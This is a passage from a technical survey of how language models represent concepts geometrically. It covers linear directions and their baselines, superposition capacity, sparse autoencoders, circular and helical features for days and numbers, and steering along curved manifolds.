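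For the steering test, they turned each readout vector into a steering vector, s_W = Σ⁻¹d_W, and added α times this vector to the final activation. Without steering, LLaMA-2's most likely next tokens after "Long live the" were "king", "King", "Queen" and "queen", in that order. With the male-to-female vector at α = 0.1, "Queen" came first. At 0.2, "queen" came first and "king" was fifth. At 0.3, the top five were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". Over a set of similar prompts, this vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but left those of "King" over "king" unchanged, as the theory predicts. The capitalisation vector raised the odds of "King" over "king" but left those of "queen" over "king" unchanged, and the French-to-Spanish vector affected neither.

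The steering test is not fully independent of the heat map. At the final layer, adding a vector s changes the log-odds of two tokens by s · (u(y₁) − u(y₀)), whatever the prompt. The changes therefore depend only on the unembedding vectors, which Park and colleagues also used to make the heat map, so the test doesn't show how the network processes text.

### Categories as corners, hierarchies as right angles

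"Animal" has no counterpart as "king" has "queen", so the definition by pairs does not cover it. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to such categories. It uses whitened unembedding vectors g(y), for which a concept's readout and steering vectors are the same.

They treat a category as a set of words. Adding the vector for "animal" to an activation should make animal words more likely without favouring dogs over cats, or mammals over birds. All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with it. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero:

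$$v_{\text{animal}}\cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal word}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Park and colleagues set the squared length of the vector equal to b. Because each category vector now has a definite length as well as a direction, one can subtract one from another. The difference v_mammal − v_animal represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. Since adding v_animal must not affect that contrast, the two vectors have to be perpendicular:

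$$v_{\text{animal}}\cdot\big(v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}\big) = 0$$

For example, let animal be (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 3, 0) and bird (2, 0, 3). Mammal minus animal is (0, 3, 0), which is perpendicular to animal. The cosine between mammal and bird is 0.31 rather than 0 because both contain the animal vector. Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, by the polytope whose corners are the category vectors. Three categories give a triangle and four usually give a tetrahedron.

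They tested this on Gemma-2B, a Google model with activations of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, supplied 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each in that vocabulary. They computed each category's vector from 70% of its words. The vector's dot product with the remaining words was close to the predicted value, and its dot product with random words was close to zero. For the noun hierarchy, the difference between a child category's vector and its parent's was nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same.

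They also added the plant-to-animal vector to activations, which raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average. In theory, this should not change the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words for any pair. The average change was only −0.06, but the standard deviation was 1.22, so a typical pair shifted in one direction or the other by about a quarter of the intended effect.

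### The same picture from nonsense

*The geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language models* (Golechha and Nandi, 2024) ran the same code on categories that should not show this structure. Golechha and Nandi made up five categories of roughly 100 unrelated words each, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The plots showed the same right angles and polytopes as the plots for animals. They also tested groups of emotion words, expecting words for joy to score negatively on the sadness vector, but the scores were scattered around zero. An expanded version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, adds that even random, untrained unembedding vectors show the same structure after whitening.

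The expanded version also explains why. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its unembedding vectors perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would then satisfy the theorem. For example, suppose a model has six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, and we invent a category "blegg" containing a, b and c, and a subcategory "lant" containing only a. By the definition above, the blegg vector is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and the lant vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their dot product and the squared length of the blegg vector are both ⅓, so the blegg vector is perpendicular to the lant vector minus the blegg vector, even though the categories are arbitrary.

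Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but high dimension has nearly the same effect. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is a sum of d terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1/d². Their cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation

$$\sqrt{d \times \frac{1}{d^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 and 0.022 for the 2,048 of Gemma-2B. A cosine near zero is what one would expect from vectors that represent nothing. In the heat map of 27 concepts, the many near-zero entries are therefore weak evidence for the causal inner product, while the blocks of related concepts still need an explanation. Polytopes are weaker evidence still. Three random vectors form a triangle, and a fourth almost never lies inside it.

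### What the new controls leave standing

Kiho Park, the first author of both papers, replied in the comments below the original post. Park agreed that the experiments had lacked baselines but disputed the result on emotions, because the critics had never estimated a vector for joy. When Park estimated one from their word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten times the chance level. A positive cosine fits the theory, since sadness and joy are both emotions and should share a component. The critics also objected that a geometry without opposites makes it impossible to steer in both directions. Subtracting the joy vector might fail to make a text sad, but the theory uses the difference v_sadness − v_joy to steer between the two, which raises sadness and lowers joy.

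Park and colleagues' 2025 version, published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, adds three controls for the right angle between the parent vector and the vector from parent to child. In one, they replaced each parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from zero. Lee and colleagues point out that this was almost bound to happen. If a child c is perpendicular to an unrelated category r, then (c − r) · r equals minus the squared length of r, which is never zero. If c and r have equal length, the cosine is −0.71.

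In another control, the researchers randomly assigned the unembedding vectors to words. This destroys all meaning but keeps each child concept's words a subset of its parent's. The right angles remained, for the same reason as with the bleggs and lants. The researchers acknowledge this and derive it in an appendix.

In the third control, the informative one, they drew 70% of the words separately for each category, so a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. With shuffled vectors the cosine fell to around −0.2, as it should for random vectors. By the blegg arithmetic, a parent with twice as many words as its child would have a cosine of −0.24. With the real vectors the cosine stayed close to zero, so the animal vector computed from one sample of words evidently applies just as well to mammals outside that sample.

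This result is narrower than "hierarchy is perpendicularity" suggests. If a category vector were a simple average and the subcategories made up the whole parent, their departures from it would cancel out by arithmetic. The only open question would then be whether any one subcategory is more "animal" than the others, and the control suggests that none is by much. The other experiments give better evidence of meaningful structure. Held-out words matched their category's vector, and sibling categories such as mammal and bird had clearly positive cosines, but neither result held after shuffling. The polytopes are not evidence by themselves. Park defends them by arguing that words should cluster at the corners, but the words do so only loosely.

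The right angles also depend on the inner product. When the researchers centred Gemma's unembedding vectors without whitening them, the cosines were no longer close to zero. This whitening can be done only at the final layer.

Hierarchy can also be represented without right angles. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, defines a concept by its attributes instead of its members. Each attribute, such as "has feathers", has a direction and a threshold, and the concept "bird" is the region where the activation exceeds the threshold for every attribute of birds. "Eagle" adds further attributes, so its region lies inside that of "bird" whatever the angles between the directions. But Xiong's existence theorem holds for any set of directions and thresholds, including random ones, so the order it guarantees has to be compared with the same kind of baseline.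 *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces hierarchical structure to which words tend to appear together.

### Raw angles that predict behaviour

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found that ordinary cosines are meaningful in the middle layers of two Llama models (3 billion and 70 billion parameters), even though training does not fix the angles. They built a direction for each of 32 scales, such as beautiful/ugly and soft/hard, by averaging the differences between the words in ten pairs of antonyms. They compared these directions with a survey in which 1,750 Americans had rated 360 words on the same scales.

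The cosine between two directions closely tracked the correlation between people's ratings on the corresponding scales. The directions were also far from perpendicular. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of their variance in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% for 32 perpendicular directions of equal length.

Kozlowski and Boutyline then steered the activations of a word such as "piano" towards "beautiful" and asked the model to rate the word on the other scales. The larger the cosine between the "beautiful" direction and another scale's direction, the more the rating on that scale moved. The effect is a change in the model's output, so it does not depend on a convention about angles. It is also consistent with the proof, which shows that the loss does not determine angles at the final layer. A particular trained network may still have informative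 angles elsewhere. Cosines near zero are expected by chance, which weakens the evidence from right angles but makes these large cosines more convincing.

### More directions than dimensions

The near-perpendicularity of random vectors makes angles harder to interpret, but it also allows a network to store many concepts. A space of d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions. If small overlaps are tolerable, it has room for far more. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, give a standard proof. Fill a vector with random entries of +1/√d and −1/√d. The chance that two such vectors have a cosine beyond ±μ is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). Adding this up over all pairs shows that one can find m directions without a single larger overlap as long as

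$$m < \exp\!\left(\frac{d\mu^2}{4}\right)$$

With 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees about 28,000 directions whose pairwise cosines are all within 0.1 of zero. Allowing cosines within 0.2 of zero raises the guaranteed number to about 6 × 10¹⁷.

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks exploit this room. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, trace it to toy networks that Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022. In that model, the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

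$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m, \qquad m > d$$

Here a feature is any property of the input, such as being about dogs, and only a few features are nonzero on any one input. Because the features' directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up some of the others, which researchers call interference.

Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition requires that feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated error. They caution against inferring superposition from neurons that respond to several unrelated things, as people often do, because rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions also produces such neurons.

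The type of decoder matters even with two features in a single dimension. Suppose the first feature pushes the activation up and the second pushes it down, so that h = z₁ − z₂, with neither value below zero. If only the second is present, with a value of 0.8, the activation is −0.8. A decoder that replaces negative numbers with zero correctly outputs zero for the first feature. A linear decoder can only multiply the activation by a constant and add another, so it cannot be correct for every input with at most one feature present. Shi and colleagues report that as the features become rarer, the share of variance that the nonlinear decoder recovers approaches 100%, while no linear decoder recovers more than half. Neither type can recover the features when both are present with the same value, because they cancel out.

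### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, as in the formula above. The second is that, for each feature i, a linear readout with its own vector b_i recovers the feature's value to within an error ε. They asked how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features if at most k are present at once. The table gives the answers, leaving out constants and the dependence on ε. Its last row comes from Vompa (2026), *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*.

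| Decoder | What the guarantee covers | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Every combination of up to k features | k log(m/k) suffice |
| Linear | Every combination of up to k features | k² log m suffice; at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) needed |
| Linear | Any one combination, with high probability | k log m suffice |

A linear readout works on every input if all cosines are below ε/k, because the total error then stays below ε even when all k features interfere in the same direction. Random directions have cosines this small once d is around k² log m/ε².

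The lower bound is harder to prove because the readout vectors may differ from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues consider the matrix of all dot products between readouts and features. Each diagonal entry must be close to 1, but the matrix's rank cannot exceed d. An earlier theorem by Noga Alon implies that, if d is too small, any large group of features contains a pair that interferes. A counting argument then shows that some readout has 2k interfering features. At least k of these shift the readout's output in the same direction, and an input containing exactly those k features causes an error larger than ε.

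Such an input may be extremely rare. Vompa considers a fixed set of features with randomly chosen directions, so some interference is positive and some is negative. The sum of k such terms typically grows with the square root of k instead of k, so the required width grows with k instead of k². To read one million features with ten present at once and an error of at most 0.5, the construction that covers every input needs about 25,800 dimensions, allowing a 1% chance that the random directions fail. Without noise and with the same 1% allowance, Vompa's bound requires about 1,530. Kimi K3's activations have 7,168 dimensions, which is between the two. With 20 features present, the requirements rise to about 103,000 and 3,060 dimensions.

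The typical case might be too optimistic an assumption for language. Vompa notes that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This overlap helps the readout, but an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" must be readable without it.

Nonlinear decoders do better because they can consider features jointly. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the first is present, with a value of 1. The dot product with the second direction is 0.6, which could be mistaken for a weak second feature. A decoder that first identifies the strongest feature and subtracts its contribution is left with (0, 0), which correctly indicates that the second is absent. Applying a nonlinear function to each linear score separately does not bring this advantage. Garg and colleagues prove that if the function always rises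 with the score, the number of dimensions needed to handle every combination remains nearly quadratic in k. This is compatible with storing two features in one dimension, because that result averages over inputs and tolerates rare failures.

Features can be recovered exactly even when their directions are far from perpendicular. In the example with (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the directions have a cosine of 0.6, yet the readouts (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recover both features exactly. Each readout only has to be perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues extend this to more features than dimensions by adding one shared vector to all the feature directions and another to all the readouts. The readouts can then still work when the features point almost the same way and each is almost perpendicular to its own readout. But this requires longer vectors. If all lengths are close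 to 1 and the permitted error is small, the features must be nearly perpendicular to one another and each must nearly coincide with its readout.

Storing features is also easier than computing with them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises two constructions for computing with features in d dimensions. One, by Hänni and colleagues, carries out logical circuits with about d^1.5 features at each step. The other, by Adler and Shavit, comes close to d² by applying a threshold after every stage. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a layer with 4,096 dimensions could compute with about 260,000 features under the first construction and 17 million under the second. Both numbers grow much more slowly with d than the number of features the layer could store, which grows exponentially.

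### How sparse autoencoders arrange directions

Researchers who study a trained network have to find its features, which the theory of storage takes as known. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each dictionary entry has an encoder vector, which helps determine when the entry is active, and a decoder vector, which the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that only angles between decoder vectors reflect similarity of meaning, because encoder vectors have to keep their entries inactive on most inputs.

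*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that, in autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the cosine between a decoder vector and its nearest neighbour was usually much higher than for random vectors. Near-duplicates were uncommon, though some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 vectors whose cosine with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. Park and colleagues would expect such overlap, since the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" both contain the vector for "animal". They suggest looking for "animal" and "mammal minus animal" instead, which would be easier to separate.

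The size of the dictionary may affect the angles too. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared entries for words that begin with "a" or with pairs such as "ab" and "ac" in two autoencoders for Google's Gemini. The median cosine among 22 such entries was 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 entries and 0.008 in one of 131,072, so the spelling patterns appeared related only in the smaller dictionary. The larger autoencoder also allowed twice as many entries to be active at a time, so size may not be the only cause.

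Groups of similar entries sometimes share a few dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped decoder vectors into clusters and counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of each cluster's variance. The median cluster had 2.18 entries per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B. Even a cluster of equally long, perpendicular vectors would give a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5, so the Mistral-7B result is not far above chance.

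Angles can also fail to show which entries belong together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) selected the three best entries each for colours, days and temperatures. It recovered these groups from records of which entries were active together, but not from the cosines between decoder vectors.

These dictionaries may not faithfully reflect the network's own features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Vompa adds that standard autoencoders read features essentially linearly, so they could miss features that a network packs more densely and decodes nonlinearly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that even an entry whose decoder vector has exactly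 the right direction can be of little use, because other entries are selected instead and it almost never becomes active. Across two autoencoders, entries that matched their target direction more closely tended to affect the target more specifically when removed, with a correlation of 0.66.

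## Concepts that need more than one dimension

In the theory of storage, each feature has a single direction, and the feature's value sets how far the activation extends along it. This suits a property that can be stronger or weaker, such as being about dogs, but not the days of the week, which form a cycle.

### The week as a circle

Suppose a network gave each day of the week a position on a line and computed "one day later" by multiplying the position by a constant c and adding a constant b. Seven steps must lead back to the starting day, which requires c⁷ = 1, so c = 1. Then 7b = 0, so b = 0. Each step therefore leaves the position unchanged, and all seven days have the same position.

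In a plane, a rotation solves the problem. Number the days from k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday, and place them on a circle:

$$\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\Big)$$

Adding one day now means turning by a seventh of a circle, or 51.4 degrees. Friday is at 205.7 degrees, and adding four days turns it by another 205.7 degrees, to 411.4. That is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, which is the position of Tuesday.

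Each day still has its own direction. Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). The dot product with that vector is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and lower for the other days, so a linear readout with a threshold of 0.8 separates Tuesday from the other days. However, no single direction can represent the day of the week as a variable with seven values in a cycle. Along the first axis, for example, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62.

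*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude may be independent, since each can vary without the other. Breeds of dog may never be active together, if each breed has its own direction. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

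Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how close they come. The first is the lowest mutual information between a and b across all rotations, which is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The circle scores high on this index because its coordinates depend on each other. If the first is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78. The other index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line. Since a line can pass through at most two of the seven days, this share is low for the circle.

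Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping the entries of sparse autoencoders according to the cosines between their decoder vectors, then rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively among 1,000 groups on a combination of the two indices. They found few other groups they could interpret, and they don't know whether the method misses irreducible features or few exist.

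### Interventions on the circles

Engels and colleagues then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 and 10, so having a circle in its activations doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

For the intervention, they took the five directions in which the activations varied most, called principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to the ideal circle. They replaced the activation at the word "Monday" with the average activation over all prompts, plus the point on the circle for another day. This removed everything else that distinguished one day from another. In the early layers, the change shifted the answer almost as much as inserting the full activation from a prompt about the other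 day. It usually worked better than inserting the five components from that prompt.

In Mistral, researchers also moved the point to different positions inside and outside the circle and recorded which day the model predicted. The results suggest that the angle encodes the day. Positions between the days are also meaningful, since "very early on Monday" lies towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" lies towards Tuesday.

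### Numbers on a helix

Whole numbers have an order, like points on a line, but their last digits repeat in a cycle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the activation for a number a between 0 and 99 as

$$h(a) = C\,\Big[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\;\text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big]^{\top}$$

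where the matrix C converts the nine values in the brackets into an activation. With one period this is an ordinary helix, a circle stretched out along a line. With four, it resembles a set of clock hands that turn at different speeds. (For a period of 2, the sine is zero for every whole number, so that hand only shows whether the number is odd or even.)

To add two numbers, the model can add the angles on each clock, as in 37 + 48:

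| Period | Position of 37 | Position of 48 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | 37 | 48 | 85 |

On the slowest clock, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so they are easy to confuse. The faster clocks distinguish 85 from 84 and 86, the slowest clock distinguishes it from 75, and the linear term distinguishes it from 185.

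Adding two angles represented by their sines and cosines requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, so a purely linear layer cannot do it. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position of the prompt. The multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later ones convert that helix into scores for the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks.

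One test of the helix gave GPT-J a prompt with the wrong first number and inserted an activation for the right one. The real activation raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. An activation computed from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. One built from the same number of principal components raised it by 6.13, and one from a polynomial of equal size by 3.09. The helix did worse than the principal components on dividing by five and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0, so the activations probably contain other information about numbers that those tasks use.

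### Counting characters to the end of a line

A language model can continue text with a fixed line width even though it receives tokens rather than a picture of the page. This requires tracking how many characters are in the current line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. (The paper calls such curves manifolds, a word also used in a different sense for the cloud of all examples of a concept.) Individual sparse autoencoder features cover stretches of the curve, and the paper compares these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports features with similar hill-shaped responses in open models.

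A curve has an advantage over a line because attention compares activations by dot products. If counts and line widths lay along one direction, the dot product of a count c and a width w would be proportional to c × w and would keep growing after the line was full. If both lie on an arc of radius 1, at angles of c and w degrees, their dot product is cos(c − w), which is highest when the count equals the width. If an attention head first rotates the counts by 8 degrees, the dot product becomes cos(c + 8 − w), which peaks when exactly 8 characters remain. Several heads with different rotations could together measure the remaining distance. The arc is a simplification, but Gurnee and colleagues find that attention heads "twist" the curves to estimate the distance to the end of the line.

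The model then has to compare the remaining space r with the length ℓ of the next word. After 52 characters of a 60-character line, 8 remain, so a 9-character word does not fit. If r and ℓ lie along perpendicular directions, a linear readout of ℓ − r is enough to decide whether to start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues found this arrangement and confirmed their account with interventions. They also constructed "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the count.

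### When distance along the curve has a meaning

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a theory of how the shape of such a curve relates to the concept. The paper treats a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the dates of a year. It scales the part of the activation that represents the concept to length 1, and assumes that each value has its own vector and that the vector changes continuously with the value. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the curve has the same topology as the concept. A cycle becomes a closed loop, and an interval becomes a curve with two ends that never crosses itself.

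These assumptions allow any amount of stretching and bending. In Mistral 7B, the weekday and month circles that Engels and colleagues plotted in two dimensions also bend through a third. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending is useful because it lets linear readouts compute more functions of the same value. For example, a linear readout can recover a value z from an arc, but recovering z² as well takes another dimension.

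A further assumption connects distances. For values that are close together, the cosine between their vectors must be a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values, and this function must be the same everywhere on the curve. Two vectors u and v of length 1 satisfy

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v) = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

because g(0) = 1. A small step of length d between values thus becomes a step of length √(−2g′(0)) · d between vectors. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem of Modell and colleagues: the length of any path along the curve equals the length of the matching path between values, times that constant.

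Straight-line distance does not have this property. On the circle of weekdays, the arc from Monday to Thursday is three times as long as the arc from Monday to Tuesday, which matches the number of days between them, but the straight line is only 2.25 times as long.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on years in GPT-2 and on dates and colours in an OpenAI model that represents whole texts as vectors. The years from 1900 to 1999 lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Recent years were further apart than earlier ones, so distances along the curve did not match the number of years between them. When the researchers instead compared these distances with differences on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step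 from 1900 to 1901. For dates, the ordinary cyclic distance gave a correlation of 0.97, and for colours the evidence was weak.

The logarithmic scale is a plausible account of the years, but the researchers introduced it after the simpler scale had failed. They also note that their method is fragile because it estimates path length by moving between neighbouring points, and one false shortcut across a bend can cause a very large error.

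### Steering along curves

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a concept with two continuous values, the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers between 0 and 999 drawn from such a distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. The researchers call the model's inferred distribution its belief. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve. Varying the standard deviation gave another curve, perpendicular to the first.

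They then tried to raise the mean from 300 to 500. Moving the activations in a straight line towards the centre for 700 raised the mean, but the distribution had become much too wide by the time the mean reached 500. Moving along a smooth curve fitted through the centres for the intermediate means kept the width close to 100. Adding the difference between two probe vectors also distorted the distribution.

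A network could in principle avoid this side effect by storing the mean of a normal distribution along a straight line. The logarithm of a normal curve is a parabola, and the average of two equally wide parabolas, centred on 300 and 700, is a parabola of the same width centred on 500. The last layer's scores are linear in the activation, apart from a final rescaling, so a straight line could produce these curves. Llama's curved representation is therefore a property of this model rather than of normal distributions. The readouts also change along the curve. Linear probes identified the mean with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer, but a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked only for nearby means.

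A straight line can fail in another way on the circle of weekdays. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday has the right angle, between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is only 0.22 from the centre, compared with 1 for the days themselves. Any readout of the circle therefore gives a signal about a fifth as strong, which other influences on the output can outweigh.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, observed something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. When they steered along straight lines, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and words that were not days sometimes became more likely than any day. When they followed a fitted curve, the probability passed through the days in order. They measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without steering, added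 up along the path:

| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The comparison is biased towards the curve, because a path from Tuesday to Friday that passes through the centres for Wednesday and Thursday is bound to produce those days on the way. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring the activations to lie on the curve. For weekdays, the fitted curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the activations they found, compared with 42% for straight-line paths. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%, so the curve left over half of the variation unexplained.

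Some concepts are less curved than this. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) divided the length of the path through the activations by the straight-line distance. For Monday and Thursday on an ideal circle, this ratio is 1.38. In language models, it varied considerably between concepts, and nonlinear steering had the greatest advantage where it was high. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) treats straight lines and fitted curves as shortest paths under different measures of distance, and learns a measure from data without a labelled centre for each value.

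Linear methods can also work when the activations lie on a curved surface. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. The ratings moved along low-dimensional surfaces, yet linear probes predicted them well, and adding a vector for an emotion shifted the ratings as intended.

### Curves that come from the fitting method

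A clear circle in a plot is weak evidence that the model represents the days in a circle, because the fit may have created it. Seven points in general position span six dimensions, and a linear map can send them to the corners of a regular heptagon in any order. Engels and colleagues restricted their probe to five dimensions to avoid overfitting, but even for seven averages placed at random, a linear map from five of the six dimensions would reproduce about five-sixths of the circle's variance. Their better evidence is that the circle often appears in the top two principal components, which they compute without using the order of the days, and that the interventions work.

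The helix carries the same risk. If the activations for 100 numbers were all perpendicular and equally long, fitting the formula and projecting the activations onto the fitted directions would produce a perfect helix, even if the numbers were shuffled. But that helix would account for less than a tenth of the activations' variance, so inserting it into the model should have little effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to shuffled numbers and found that it had no causal relevance. Their results also did not change meaningfully when they fitted the helix on some numbers and tested it on others.

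A fit may also hold only over the range the researchers chose. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a language model's representations of character counts with an idealised helix. The helix accounted for 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300.

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared possible shapes for how models represent numbers in arithmetic, using the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark. Their baseline was a cubic polynomial, a smooth, non-repeating curve. They accepted a circle, helix or other named shape only if it was at least about 150 times as probable as the baseline, given the data. Their strictest grade also required the result to pass a test with permuted labels. In all 338 of the clearest cases, the best shape was either a torus, which combines two circles,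 or a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the number. This result is consistent with the helix account and refines it.

They also tested whether each shape belongs to the concept it was assigned to. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle for the last digit might belong to that intermediate product instead. The researchers removed the directions of related concepts and fitted the shapes again. The evidence for the shape became stronger in 19% of 1,330 tests, and they classified the shapes in the other 81% as inherited from a related concept. The 81% is partly a result of the test's design, because it classifies a shape as inherited whenever the concept is a function of just one of the others. Interventions on inherited shapes affected the model's output about as often as interventions on the rest, so an intervention can succeed even if the shape has been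 assigned to the wrong concept.

### One subspace per concept, and a counterexample

The circles refute the strong hypothesis if it means that a network represents every concept it uses along a single line, but they don't rule out that every concept has a subspace. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in this broader sense. They revise the superposition hypothesis to describe an activation as a sum of irreducible features, each in its own low-dimensional subspace that is nearly perpendicular to the others.

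The revised claim is harder to refute, since any set of activations lies in some subspace. It is informative only if the subspaces are small and mostly separate. Kumar and colleagues found that 78% to 91% of pairs of arithmetic concepts overlapped more than expected by chance. Some overlap is unavoidable because digits, carries and sums all depend on the same two numbers.

Concentric codes are a harder case because they store several variables in the same subspace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. These networks read one token at a time and keep a single activation vector as their memory. The smallest networks encoded a symbol's identity by the direction of a vector and its place in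 the sequence by the vector's length.

A toy version with two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), shows why this is not linear. Let the network add the first symbol at full length and the second at a tenth:

| Sequence | Activation |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

The two coordinates always add up to 1.1, so a linear readout gains nothing from using both. Sorted by the second coordinate, the activations are 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1, and the corresponding second symbols are A, B, A and B, so no threshold separates A from B. A decoder has to identify the first symbol, subtract its contribution, and then read what remains. The network does this as it generates the sequence, because each symbol it outputs becomes its next input. Csordás and colleagues call this kind of representation an onion.

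The researchers tried to change one symbol in the stored sequence under three assumptions: that each position has its own subspace, that each pair of neighbouring symbols has its own subspace, or that scale encodes position. The table gives the percentage of successful changes by the number of dimensions in the activation.

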